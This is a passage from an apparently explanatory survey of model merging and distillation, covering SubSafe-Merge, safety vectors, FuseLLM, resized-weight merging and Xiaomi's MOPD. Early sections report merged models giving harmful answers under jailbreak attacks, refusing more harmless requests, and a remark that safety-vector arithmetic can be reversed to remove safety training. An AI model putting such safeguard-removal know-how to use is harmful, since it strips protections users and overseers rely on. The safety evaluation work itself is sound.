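| with mathematics | 6 | 12 |
| with uncensored version | 30 | 34 |
| Mistral-7B, unmerged | 50 | 50 |
| with mathematics | 64 | 54 |
| with uncensored version | 58 | 68 |

The two mathematics merges of Qwen and Llama gave harmful answers at similar rates on plain requests but not under attack. A second attack widened the gap, drawing harmful answers to 66–76% of requests from Qwen's merges and 22–24% from Llama's. Ma and colleagues conclude that a developer can't use a low rate on plain requests to predict how a model will hold up under attack. A high rate is still informative, since every model in the table that often failed on plain requests also often failed under attack.

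Merging is not the main cause of this weakness. Unmerged Qwen did worse under attack than its merge with the mathematics specialist. Gemma-2-9B, one of three other models tested, gave harmful answers to 2% of plain requests after a mathematics merge and to 60% under attack. The unmerged model gave harmful answers to 64% under the same attack.

### Refusing without judging

A damaged merged model can also look successful if it is judged by how many requests it refuses. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, trained two specialist safety models from Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. One graded medical requests on a four-level scale of harm, and the other refused harmful requests even when the user had disguised them. They merged the two, giving each equal weight. All figures are percentages.

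| Model | Harm graded correctly | Attacks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading specialist | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Averaging | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The merged models kept nearly all of the refusal behavior but could barely grade anymore. They scored below the 25% or so expected from random guessing among four grades, so they probably often gave no grade at all. They also refused many more harmless requests than the original model did.

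Choudhary and colleagues attribute the problem to the difference in size between the two specialists' changes. The refusal specialist was trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading specialist on 9,000, and the refusal specialist's task vector was four to five times as long in every layer. TIES resolves conflicts in favor of the larger change, which came from the refusal specialist in 73.5% of conflicts. The two task vectors were almost orthogonal, so they did not oppose each other overall.

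But size can't be the whole explanation. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal specialist on only 9,000 examples, the model merged by averaging still graded 10.5% of requests correctly, and the one merged with TIES 0.4%. The model merged using DARE with TIES improved to 20.0%, but it then refused 29.2% of attacks, hardly more than the original Gemma.

### Screening the changes before merging

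A developer could try to find the harmful part of a task vector and remove it. Ma and colleagues used the difference between each aligned model and a version that had lost its refusals to find the directions in weight space most closely tied to refusing in each layer. They then calculated what share of a specialist's task vector, by squared length, lies in these directions.

If a task vector is (0.3, 0.4) and refusals depend only on the first weight, the overlap is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.09 / 0.25, or 36%. SubSafe-Merge removes the overlapping part and merges the rest, here (0, 0.4).

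The overlap was about 0.1% for the mathematics and code specialists and 99% for the uncensored version. With Qwen, removing the overlap cut the share of harmful answers from 46% to 18%, while the score on grade-school mathematics stayed at 80%. SafeMERGE, an earlier method that works on whole layers, did about as well in the same comparison.

The 99% overlap is close to circular evidence, because Ma and colleagues defined the directions using the same kind of uncensored model. A different uncensored model, whose makers had removed the refusals by further training, had an overlap of only 0.1%. Merging it into Qwen still raised the share of harmful answers from 20% to 47%, and SubSafe-Merge reduced it only to 45%. Before merging, that model gave harmful answers to 63% of requests, so questioning it directly would have exposed the problem. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this is the more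 sensitive check.

### Adding refusals back

The opposite approach leaves the specialist's changes alone and adds refusal behavior on top. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, compute a safety vector, which is a weight difference that carries refusal behavior:

safety vector = aligned model's weights − unaligned copy's weights

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + γ · safety vector

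The idea is that fine-tuning for a task also moves the model backwards along the safety vector. If fine-tuning moves the model by −0.6 times the vector, adding 0.5 times the vector leaves a net shift of only −0.1 times the vector.

Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five harmless datasets: instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, programming, and mathematics. They used γ = 0.5 throughout and had GPT-4 judge the answers to 550 harmful questions. The original model answered 2.2% of the questions unsafely. Full fine-tuning raised this to an average of 22.2% across the five datasets, and adding the safety vector lowered it to 4.7%. With LoRA fine-tuning, the safety vector lowered the average from 33.6% to 13.2%. The best reported results on three other sets of questions were drops in the average from 9.2% to 1.5% with full fine-tuning and from 18.6% to 5.1% with LoRA.

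The repair worked less well in other languages. On a Vietnamese translation of the questions, the share of unsafe answers from the LoRA models fell from 53.6% to 27.4%, still far above the original model's 10.2%.

Bhardwaj and colleagues report relative losses in task performance of 2.41% for LoRA and 0.47% for full fine-tuning. The LoRA models lost an average of 0.8 points, but fine-tuning had gained them only 4.1, so the repair removed about a fifth of that gain. The fully fine-tuned models lost about 1% of their gain. Both estimates are rough, since the largest single loss, in programming with LoRA, was two problems out of 164.

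None of the five task tests consists of harmless requests that sound dangerous, which a model that refuses too much would wrongly reject. The safety vector also requires making or finding an unaligned copy of the model. Song and Zheng point out that anyone can use the same arithmetic in reverse to remove safety training.

Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired fine-tuned models, not merges. The formula applies unchanged to a merge, but a merge contains the drift of several specialists, so a γ that suits one specialist may be too small or too large.

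### Text that breaks down

Adding and subtracting weight changes can also make a model's writing worse. According to Song and Zheng, subtracting a task vector strongly enough to remove a bias often makes a model less fluent. A more severe form of damage is text degeneration. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on models that read scanned documents, describes it as a tendency to write repetitive or generic text or to get stuck in a loop. A model gets stuck when a token or phrase becomes so probable after itself that the model keeps producing it.

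Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, found that merging can cause such breakdowns in parts of the output even when overall performance seems to improve. They studied sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and merged them by task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE with TIES to adapt them to different people's preferences, by interpolation or by extrapolation.

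In the simplest case, interpolation and extrapolation are both task arithmetic with a single task vector, the change that preference training made to a model's weights. Preference training teaches a model to write the kind of answers people prefer. A scaling coefficient between 0 and 1 interpolates, and one above 1 extrapolates. If training raised a weight from 1.0 to 1.2, a coefficient of 0.5 gives 1.1 and a coefficient of 1.5 gives 1.3. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, proposed extrapolation as a way to save training. They argue that preference training changes the weights only slightly and adds no new knowledge, so a developer can stop early and extend the change by calculation. Extrapolation seems riskier than interpolation because the resulting weights are not between those of two working models, and no training step has corrected them.

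A merge can raise a model's average score while making some of its answers unusable. Suppose a model's answers average 70 points before a merge. Afterward, 97% of the answers score 74 and the other 3% are endless loops that score zero. The average rises to 0.97 × 74 ≈ 71.8, although about one user in thirty gets an unusable answer.

The measured damage also depends on the type of test. In a multiple-choice test, the testing program usually compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed answers, and the model writes nothing. Before Lee and colleagues repaired it with PRISM, the plain average of mathematics and code specialists averaged 54.9 on five multiple-choice tests, two points below the mathematics specialist. On competition problems that require a written solution, it scored 5.8, while the two specialists scored 53.6 and 41.4. On grade-school problems, it scored 22.0,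 while both specialists scored above 80.

Small errors build up in long answers, which may explain part of this difference. If each token has a 0.5% chance of sending an answer permanently off course, a 500-token answer has a 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8%, chance of staying on course. Multiple-choice answers are too short for errors to build up much. A developer can detect much of this problem with little effort by having the merged model write a few hundred long answers and counting those that repeat themselves or reach the length limit.

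### Testing the merged model itself

Safety tests of the source models can't replace tests of the merged model. After training on equal amounts of data, the Gemma refusal specialist refused 77.0% of attacks and the grading specialist refused 0.8%. Merging them by averaging gave a model that refused 58.8%, compared with 69.2% for TIES and 29.2% for DARE with TIES. The merging method mattered a great deal here, unlike in the 120 merges by Ma and colleagues, and the ranking of the three methods could not have been predicted from the two specialists' scores.

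Testing one finished model adds little work. The plain test used by Ma and colleagues takes 400 answers and 800 classifications. Running it on each of the 1,000 candidates in Sakana's search for settings would take 400,000 more answers, on top of the million or so already required for the mathematics questions. The developer can avoid this by testing only the winner, but has to go back to the search if the winner fails.

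Attack tests take more computation per request, which is probably why Ma and colleagues used only 50 requests for most of them. With so few requests, the measured 28% for Qwen's mathematics merge is compatible with a true rate from 17% to 42%. People also need to do some of the checking. When Ma and colleagues labeled 100 answers by hand, their two-classifier rule gave a different label on 16.

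## Combining models of different designs: FuseLLM

Nearly all the merges described so far combined fine-tuned copies of one base model. The usual formulas largely assume a shared base model or, as *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) notes, at least weight matrices of compatible shapes. A Llama model and a Gemma model usually meet neither condition.

If a layer in one model has a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and the corresponding layer in another has 5,120 by 5,120, more than nine million weights in the larger matrix have no counterpart in the smaller one. Even if the matrices had the same shape, the neurons of separately trained networks would need to be matched before merging. *Low-Rank and Sparse Model Merging for Multi-Lingual Speech Recognition and Translation* (2025) lists several methods for doing this.

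Matching neurons doesn't resolve differences between tokenizers, which split text into tokens and number them. A model has a separate row of weights for each token, and row 5,000 may stand for "river" in one model and a fragment of computer code in another. The same word may also be a single token in one model and two tokens in the other.

*Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models* (Wan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced FuseLLM, an early form of distillation from several teachers. FuseLLM combines the models' predictions instead of their weights. This works for models of different designs because any language model can read a text and give probabilities for the next token. The source models date from 2023 and are long out of use, but later methods for combining models of different designs still involve most of the same steps and costs.

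### From three models to one

The three source models, Llama-2, OpenLLaMA and MPT, each had seven billion weights. The target model started as a copy of Llama-2. The training text was MiniPile, about a million documents with 1.8 billion tokens in total, less than 0.1% of what Llama-2 had trained on.

Each source model first processes the whole collection. At every position, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, the full list of tokens it can use, and the program records these probabilities. Unlike in the off-policy and on-policy distillation described earlier, neither the teachers nor the student generates any text.

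The program then translates the records into Llama-2's tokens. It pairs up the positions in the two token sequences and matches the vocabularies by spelling. FuseLLM picks the token with the smallest edit distance, which is the number of letters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one token into the other. For "immediately" and "immediate", the distance is two. An earlier method accepted only exact matches. If one model gave "immediately" a probability of 0.03 and the other vocabulary had only "immediate", that method discarded the value. If two paired positions held "get" and "gets", it discarded the whole list of probabilities and treated a single token as certain.

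Spelling is a crude guide to meaning, since "now" and "not" differ by only one letter. But the final model's average score on a set of reasoning tasks was almost the same with exact matching (41.57) as with edit distance (41.75).

FuseLLM then reduces the three sets of predictions to one by keeping, for each text, those of the source model that predicted it best. It measures this by the average negative logarithm of the probabilities a model gave to the tokens that actually came next, where lower is better. Suppose a text has two tokens, to which model A gave probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 and model B gave 0.4 and 0.4. The averages are 1.15 for A and 0.92 for B, so FuseLLM uses B's predictions for both tokens, although A did better on the first. Wan and colleagues also tried a weighted average of all three models' predictions, which lowered the reasoning score to 41.04. Because Llama-2 is both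 a source and the target's starting version, the target gets no new information from texts that Llama-2 predicted best.

The last step is to train the target on

loss = 0.9 · L_text + 0.1 · L_fusion

where L_text is the ordinary training loss on the token that came next, and L_fusion measures how far the target's probabilities are from the selected ones. With these weights, FuseLLM is mostly continued training, to which the other models' predictions add a little.

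### Storing and computing the predictions

Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. At two bytes per probability, one model's record of the whole collection takes up

1.8 billion positions × 32,000 tokens × 2 bytes ≈ 115 TB

Three source models need at least 345 TB, over 140 times the data a computer has to move to merge Rio 3.5, even though the models have less than a fiftieth as many weights.

Most of these probabilities are close to zero. The program released with FuseLLM keeps only the ten highest-scoring tokens at each position. If each takes two bytes for its value and two for its token number, the record shrinks to

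1.8 billion positions × 10 tokens × 4 bytes = 72 GB

which is 1,600 times smaller and fits on a laptop. In return, the target learns nothing from the source models about how the other 31,990 tokens compare. The saving is even larger for current models, many of which have vocabularies of around 150,000 tokens. A full record would then take 540 TB per model, while a record of the top ten would hardly grow. *InfiGFusion*, a later fusion method, also keeps only the highest-scoring tokens.

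A developer could run the source models during training instead of storing their predictions. But at two bytes per weight, three models of this size take up 42 GB, and each graphics processor that Wan and colleagues used had 40 GB. The target model and its training state also need memory. Developers can also reuse stored predictions in several training runs.

Keeping ten tokens does not reduce the computation, because a model has to score every token to find the best ten. Training the target took about 33 hours on eight A100 processors, or 264 GPU-hours. This figure seems to exclude running the source models over the collection. By the rule of thumb used earlier, training takes six operations per weight per token and running a model takes two, so running three source models of the target's size takes as many operations as training the target. If both steps run equally efficiently, the total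 is closer to 530 GPU-hours. Each additional source model of that size adds a third of the training computation.

### What the target gained

Wan and colleagues compared FuseLLM with its source models and with two other ways to improve Llama-2: continued training on the same text without the other models, and ordinary distillation from a larger Llama-2 with 13 billion weights. The table gives average scores.

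| Model | Reasoning (27 tasks) | Code (10 languages) | Common sense (5 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 39.70 | 14.63 | 63.76 |
| MPT | 33.38 | 17.26 | 61.13 |
| OpenLLaMA | 33.87 | 18.11 | 59.78 |
| Llama-2, continued training | 40.44 | 14.83 | 63.86 |
| Llama-2, distilled from 13B | 40.88 | 15.45 | 64.41 |
| FuseLLM | 41.75 | 15.56 | 64.56 |

FuseLLM scored higher than Llama-2 by 2.1 points in reasoning, 0.8 in common sense and 0.9 in code. Continued training alone added 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 points, so most of the small gain came from the other models.

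Code is the best test of fusion because both other source models were better at it than Llama-2. FuseLLM closed 0.93 points, or 27%, of Llama-2's 3.48-point gap to OpenLLaMA. Wan and colleagues attribute the limited gain to Llama-2's weakness as a starting point and the small share of code in MiniPile, which they estimate at 7.6%. When they started from OpenLLaMA instead, its code score fell from 18.11 to 17.75. Training OpenLLaMA on MiniPile without fusion lowered the score to 17.13, so fusion reduced this loss, but a developer interested in code would have done better to use the original OpenLLaMA.

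FuseLLM also did much worse than Llama-2 on some tasks, which the average doesn't show. On a task about geometric shapes, Llama-2 scored 34.4 and FuseLLM 22.8. The training text probably caused most of this drop, because continued training alone lowered the score even more, though the other two source models had also scored zero on the task.

The comparison with the larger teacher is harder to interpret. The 13-billion-weight model scored 47.92 in reasoning, far above any of FuseLLM's sources, yet distilling it helped less than fusing them. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that variety among teachers can matter more than size. It could also mean that this kind of training transfers little from any teacher, since the distilled model recovered only 14% of the 13-billion-weight model's lead.

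Wan and colleagues also argue that fusion speeds up learning. FuseLLM matched the best reasoning score of continued training after 0.52 billion tokens instead of 1.57 billion. They report this as a 3.9-fold reduction in tokens, though the two figures give 3.0. Fusion uses about twice as much computation per token when the source models are included, so it reduces total computation by about a third.

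### FuseChat and better alignment

FuseChat, the successor to FuseLLM, combines chat models and adds a merging step. The developer picks one model as the pivot and fuses it with each of the others separately, using token alignment and a short training run as in FuseLLM. This produces several target models of the same structure and size. *SeMe* (2025) describes them as matching the pivot in both structure and meaning, which allows the developer to merge their weights.

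With six source models, this takes five training runs and one merge. Adding a seventh model later takes one more run and a new merge, whereas FuseLLM would have to repeat its training with all seven. In effect, FuseChat uses distillation to create the shared base that merging requires.

Other researchers tried to improve on matching tokens by spelling. *Probabilistic Token Alignment for Large Language Model Fusion* (2025) uses the models' probabilities to decide which tokens correspond. *InfiFusion* (2025) builds on Universal Logit Distillation, which compares the two models' probabilities in order of size, largest with largest and so on. This works for any pair of vocabularies because it ignores which tokens the probabilities belong to. But if a teacher gave "yes" a probability of 0.9 and a student gave "no" the same probability, this comparison alone would show perfect agreement, so the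 student also needs the ordinary loss on the correct token.

### Resizing one model to fit another

Two approaches from 2026 go back to combining weights. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (Fan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes the simpler one, which reshapes one model and then takes a weighted average, with no training or neuron matching.

Fan and colleagues enlarge the smaller model by copying its weights into matrices of the larger size and filling the remaining places with zeros. They add any extra layers with weights that pass the signal through unchanged. An enlarged Qwen2.5-14B solved 88.0% of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 87.8% for the original. To shrink the larger model, they cut off the surplus rows and columns of each matrix and drop the last layers. Qwen2.5-32B solved only 1.1% of the problems after being cut down to the 14B size.

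All the pairs came from one generation of Qwen models, which share a tokenizer and a general layout. The table gives average scores over 16 benchmarks.

| Pair | Smaller model | Larger model | Merge as reported | Best single merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, enlarged, with 32B | 70.4 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, enlarged, with 8B | 62.8 | 68.5 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, enlarged, with 32B | 74.3 | 74.7 | 77.4 | 76.1 |
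| Qwen2.5-3B with 32B, cut down | 54.6 | 74.2 | 57.2 | 55.5 |

Fan and colleagues tried four or five mixing ratios for each pair and took the best result separately for every benchmark, so no single model achieved all the reported scores. The last column is fairer because it uses only the ratio with the highest average, although choosing that ratio still relies on the test results. By this measure, the merged model scored 0.6 to 1.4 points above the better model in the first three rows. In the last row, it recovered about 5% of the larger model's lead.

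Gains of this size are hard to tell from measurement error. The unmerged Qwen3-14B averages 74.3 in one of the paper's tables and 75.2 in another, mainly because its score on one coding test differs by eight points. Random changes to the weights can also help. On the math problems, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 65.7% to 70.3% with 2% of the cut-down model mixed in, and to 68.1% with an equal amount of random noise. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the merge added 8.3 points and noise only 1.4, so merging does seem to transfer something useful.

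These merges can absorb only a little of a second model. All the merges in the table contain at most 5% of one of the two models. When Fan and colleagues mixed Qwen2.5-14B and 32B more evenly, the share of math problems solved fell to 7.8% with one fifth of the larger model and 1.2% with half, then recovered to 86.0% with four fifths. A high loss barrier between the two models would produce this pattern. A merge that must stay this close to one model can adjust it slightly but can't give it the full skills of another.

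Merging the 14B and 32B models moves about 160 GB of data, which takes a little over a minute at the disk speed assumed earlier.

### Merging encoded weights

Soro, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LS-Merge*, tried the harder case of merging models from different families. They trained an autoencoder, a network that turns its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from that code. The input was a language model's weights, cut into short pieces. Models of different shapes got separate autoencoders that produced codes of the same size, and the researchers averaged these codes instead of the weights.

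Codes from different families are distributed differently, so LS-Merge shifts and stretches the source model's codes to give them the same mean and spread as the target's. For a single number, the rule is

aligned code = target mean + (target spread / source spread) · (code − source mean)

If the source's codes have a mean of 2 and a spread of 4, and the target's have a mean of 1 and a spread of 2, a code of 6 from the source becomes 1 + (2/4) · (6 − 2) = 3. The full version also matches the correlations between the numbers in a code. A decoder then turns the mixed code back into weights of the target's shape.

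Soro and colleagues merged Gemma-3-4B into Gemma-3-1B, where source shares of 5% to 20% worked best. They also merged Llama-3.2-1B into Gemma-3-1B with a source share of 10%. The second merge raised Gemma's score on a broad knowledge test from 40.8 to 42.1, closing 23% of the gap to Llama's 46.6. On a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, the score rose from 49.1 to 50.1, closing 8% of the gap to Llama's 61.6.

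These points may not have come from Llama. Soro and colleagues also merged Gemma-3-1B with itself, by averaging several slightly different codes for the same weights. In a separate evaluation, this raised its knowledge score from 32.2 to 35.1, a larger gain than merging with Llama produced. The alignment step is also a reason for doubt, because it matches the overall statistics of the codes without checking whether the weights they encode have similar functions.

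Training an autoencoder on one graphics processor takes one to two hours for a model with one billion weights and three to four hours for one with seven billion. After that, encoding and decoding take 5 to 10 seconds, so trying another mixing ratio takes almost no time apart from the testing. The autoencoder must also preserve the weights very accurately. One trained on Gemma-3-4B could compress the 1B model, which it had not been trained on, by a factor of 1.6 with little loss. At a factor of 4, the 1B model's knowledge score fell to 25.0, which is what guessing among four answers would produce.

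## Training one model from several teachers: MiMo-V2-Flash

FuseLLM's student trained on text that neither it nor its teachers had written. Several large developers now combine their specialists by having the student write the text itself. One of them is the electronics company Xiaomi, which used this approach for MiMo-V2-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model that has 309 billion weights and uses 15 billion of them for each token. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, set out Xiaomi's method, whose name stands for multi-teacher on-policy distillation. (They are a different group from the Ma and colleagues who ran the safety tests above.)

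The method has three stages.

1. Fine-tune a base model on a broad set of examples from every domain the final model should handle.
2. Copy the result once for each domain and train each copy by reinforcement learning, with whatever rewards suit its domain. These copies become the teachers, and their weights no longer change.
3. Take another copy of the stage-one model as the student. The student answers a prompt, the teacher for that prompt's domain scores every token of the answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Repeat with new prompts.

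For an answer of T tokens, the student's training minimizes

loss = (1/T) · sum over all T positions of D(student ‖ teacher)

where D is the KL divergence from the first section. Because the student comes first, researchers call this the reverse KL divergence.

### One token, worked through

Suppose the student is halfway through a word problem and its next word could be "add", "subtract" or "divide".

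| | add | subtract | divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| log (teacher / student) | −1.61 | 0.69 | 0 |

The divergence at this position is

0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.8) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.53

A real vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so Xiaomi's default version scores only the token the student wrote. The score is the logarithm in the last row. If the student wrote "add", the score is −1.61, and training makes "add" less likely in this context. Most of the probability it loses goes to "subtract", the student's next most likely word. If the student wrote "subtract", the score is 0.69, and training makes that word more likely. Averaged over the student's own choices, the score is 0.5 × (−1.61) + 0.4 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ −0.53, which is the negative of the divergence. The one-token version therefore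 moves the student in the right direction on average, but with more noise. Ma and colleagues cap the scores at 5 in either direction so that a single odd token can't dominate an update.

Putting the student first matters a lot. *Branch and Consolidate* reports that in a similar system, the teacher-first version lost 46.7 points because the student spread its probability over too many of the teacher's possible tokens.

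### The case for it

Reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole answer. A 10,000-token solution to a math problem may be marked only right or wrong, which doesn't show which steps helped. In distillation, a teacher model scores each of the 10,000 tokens. For reinforcement learning, Ma and colleagues also had the model write eight answers to each prompt so that the program could compare them, whereas distillation needed only one.

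The student also trains on its own mistakes. A teacher's solutions rarely contain the mistakes a weaker model makes, so a student trained only on them learns little about how to recover. When it makes a mistake in use, it has to continue a text unlike any it trained on, which makes further errors more likely. Researchers call this exposure bias. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives it as a reason to avoid training on text the teachers wrote, and argues that it is worst for a model that has to work in every domain at once.

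The third argument is that teams can work in parallel. If one team's run fails, only that run has to start again, whereas restarting joint reinforcement learning affects everyone. Merging has the same advantage over joint training, because it also starts from separately trained specialists. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this in their comparison of methods, but argue that only MOPD combines parallel work with scores for every token and training on the student's own text.

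### Xiaomi's comparison

Ma and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, using teachers for mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. Their "normalised score" is recovery, as described in the first section, measured from the stage-one model and averaged over the three domains. The table also gives recovery in each domain, calculated from their test scores.

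| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPD | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.937 |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.882 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.857 |
| Off-policy training on the teachers' answers | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.824 |
| Reinforcement learning, one domain after another | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.775 |
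| Plain averaging | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.328 |

MOPD had the highest average score and the most even results. Training on one domain after another did worst in mathematics, the second of its three stages. Ma and colleagues saw the mathematics score fall again while the model trained on software.

MOPD's lead over joint reinforcement learning is uncertain. Over 60% of it comes from software engineering, where MOPD solved 50.4% of the tasks and joint training solved 48.8%. That is a difference of eight tasks out of 500, with one attempt at each, and could easily be due to chance. The lead over task arithmetic is larger and comes mostly from mathematics, where Ma and colleagues averaged the results of 32 attempts at each question.

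Task arithmetic did well for a method that needs no training after the teachers are finished. All three teachers started from a model that had already learned the basics of every domain. Starting from such a model also helped merging in the Google study and MergeBench. Plain averaging keeps only a third of each teacher's changes, which probably explains much of its low score.

### Teachers from the same family

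FuseLLM could learn from models of other designs, but MOPD's student got worse when Ma and colleagues replaced its mathematics teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and more capable outside model. The student's average on two years of AIME problems fell from 50.0 before distillation to 48.6, whereas the original teacher had raised it to 58.4. With a version of the loss that uses the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed and the student solved less than 1% of the problems.

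At the start of training, the average divergence between student and teacher was about 0.19 per token with the outside teacher and 0.04 with the original one. When the teacher assigns low probability to the student's usual wording, nearly every token gets a negative score, including tokens in correct solutions. Training then discourages most of what the student writes, while the student rarely produces what the teacher would have written. This result comes from one teacher in one domain, and training might have stayed stable with other settings. But it suggests that a shared starting model helps MOPD for much the same reason it helps merging, which is that the models have not moved far apart.

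A second round of distillation can recover some of what the first one missed. Ma and colleagues distilled again using new mathematics and instruction-following teachers, which raised average recovery from 0.937 to 0.986, but they first had to train both teachers from the finished student.

### Results on the full-size model

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares the student with its best teacher on twelve tests. The table shows eight of them, plus instruction-following results from the later paper by Ma and colleagues. In two rows, the best teacher was an earlier version of the student.

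| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Tau2-Bench (tool use) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
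| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 84.9 | 84.9 (itself) | 84.3 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 (itself) | 86.2 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The technical report's own results contradict its claim that the method keeps the strongest teacher's peak performance "across all domains". On web research, the student gained 2.9 of a possible 9.2 points (32%). Creative writing fell by 3.9 points, even though the student only had to stay as good as it already was. The later paper leaves out both tests and reports two shortfalls, 2.2 points in instruction following and 0.8 in software engineering. There is a reason for the omission, since that paper covers only teachers trained by reinforcement learning and the web-research teacher was a fine-tuned model. Still, someone who read only the later paper would get too favorable a picture of the method.

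Where the student beat its teachers, imitation may not be the whole explanation. By default, Xiaomi adds a second term to each token's score:

score = log (teacher / student) + α · (reward for the outcome)

α sets the weight of the reward. Imitation alone only trains the student to match the teacher, while a reward for correct answers can make it better than the teacher. Most of the margins are also small. On AIME 2025, which has 30 questions, 0.2 points is less than a tenth of a question.

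Neither publication reports a merge of the full-size specialists, so the comparison with merging rests on the 30-billion-weight model.

### Why the teachers add little waiting, and what they still cost

A language model generates text slowly because it can produce each token only after the one before it. Scoring a finished answer is much faster because the teacher computes the probabilities of all the answer's tokens in one parallel pass. Xiaomi runs each teacher as a separate service. As soon as the student finishes an answer, the program sends it to the right teacher while the student continues generating others. By the time the slowest answer is done, the teachers have scored most of the rest. Ma and colleagues report "nearly no measurable" extra running time.

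Other processors still have to do the teachers' scoring, which by the rule of thumb used earlier accounts for about a fifth of all the operations. The student's writing and training account for the rest. The teachers also need memory. MiMo-V2-Flash stores most of its weights in one byte each, so each copy takes about 309 GB. If each of the five domains that Ma and colleagues list has its own teacher, the teachers occupy about 1.5 TB of memory while in use.

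Training the teachers adds more to the total. In the Qwen3-30B-A3B comparison, the teachers trained on about 500,000 answers, with about 175,000 each for mathematics and instruction following and 150,000 for software engineering. Ma and colleagues emphasize that distillation then needed only about 25,000 answers to level off in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while joint reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain. But joint reinforcement learning needs no separate teachers, and MOPD used more answers overall once the teachers' training is counted. Leaving that training out is fairer for a developer who already has the specialists, though that developer could also merge them.

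On-policy training takes more resources when the task involves taking actions. A student learning to fix software, for example, has to edit real files and run real tests while it trains. Xie and colleagues point out that off-policy training avoids this because the student learns from recorded sessions of its teachers. Xiaomi ran more than 10,000 isolated computing environments at once for its reinforcement learning on code.

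According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA used 128 server nodes with GB200 chips to distill the larger model, Super, with separate groups of processors for the teachers. NVIDIA also found that scores on some tests peaked within a few steps and then declined, so a developer has to keep testing the student during training and choose where to stop. The smaller model, Lightning, did not go through this distillation stage.

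### How other developers use it

Z.ai trained GLM-5 in successive stages for reasoning, for acting as an agent and for general use. Each stage can erode skills learned in earlier ones. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a final distillation stage that restores the lost skills, using versions of the model saved at the end of earlier stages as teachers. The student writes one answer to each prompt, with 1,024 answers in a batch. This method doesn't require separate specialists, because the teachers come from training that was needed anyway.

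DeepSeek went further by replacing its previous model's stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The teachers specialize in different subjects, and some also differ in how long they reason before answering. The report states that combining specialists through their outputs largely avoids the losses common in weight merging and mixed reinforcement learning.

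DeepSeek also rejected the one-token score as too noisy and often unstable. It instead compares the probabilities that the student and teacher give to every token in the vocabulary. Storing these probabilities takes a lot of space, as it did for FuseLLM. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a batch of 1,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each takes 2 TB. DeepSeek therefore stores only the output of the teacher's last hidden layer at each position and recovers the probabilities from it with one more matrix multiplication. If that output has 7,000 numbers, the batch takes 140 GB. The teachers' weights stay in shared storage, and the program loads them when needed.

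It is not yet clear whether the full probabilities are worth this effort. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with seven specialist teachers. The model's developers had software for full probabilities but chose the one-token score. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, recovery was 0.937 with the one-token score and 0.909 with the 64-token version. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that the other tokens may matter more when many specialists teach one model. That would reconcile DeepSeek's choice with the results of Ma and colleagues, who used only three teachers, all close to the student.

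Moonshot AI used nine teachers to train *Kimi K3* (2026), a model with 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active at a time. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, an outside analysis, there was one teacher for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. The student therefore learns when to think briefly as well as what to answer.

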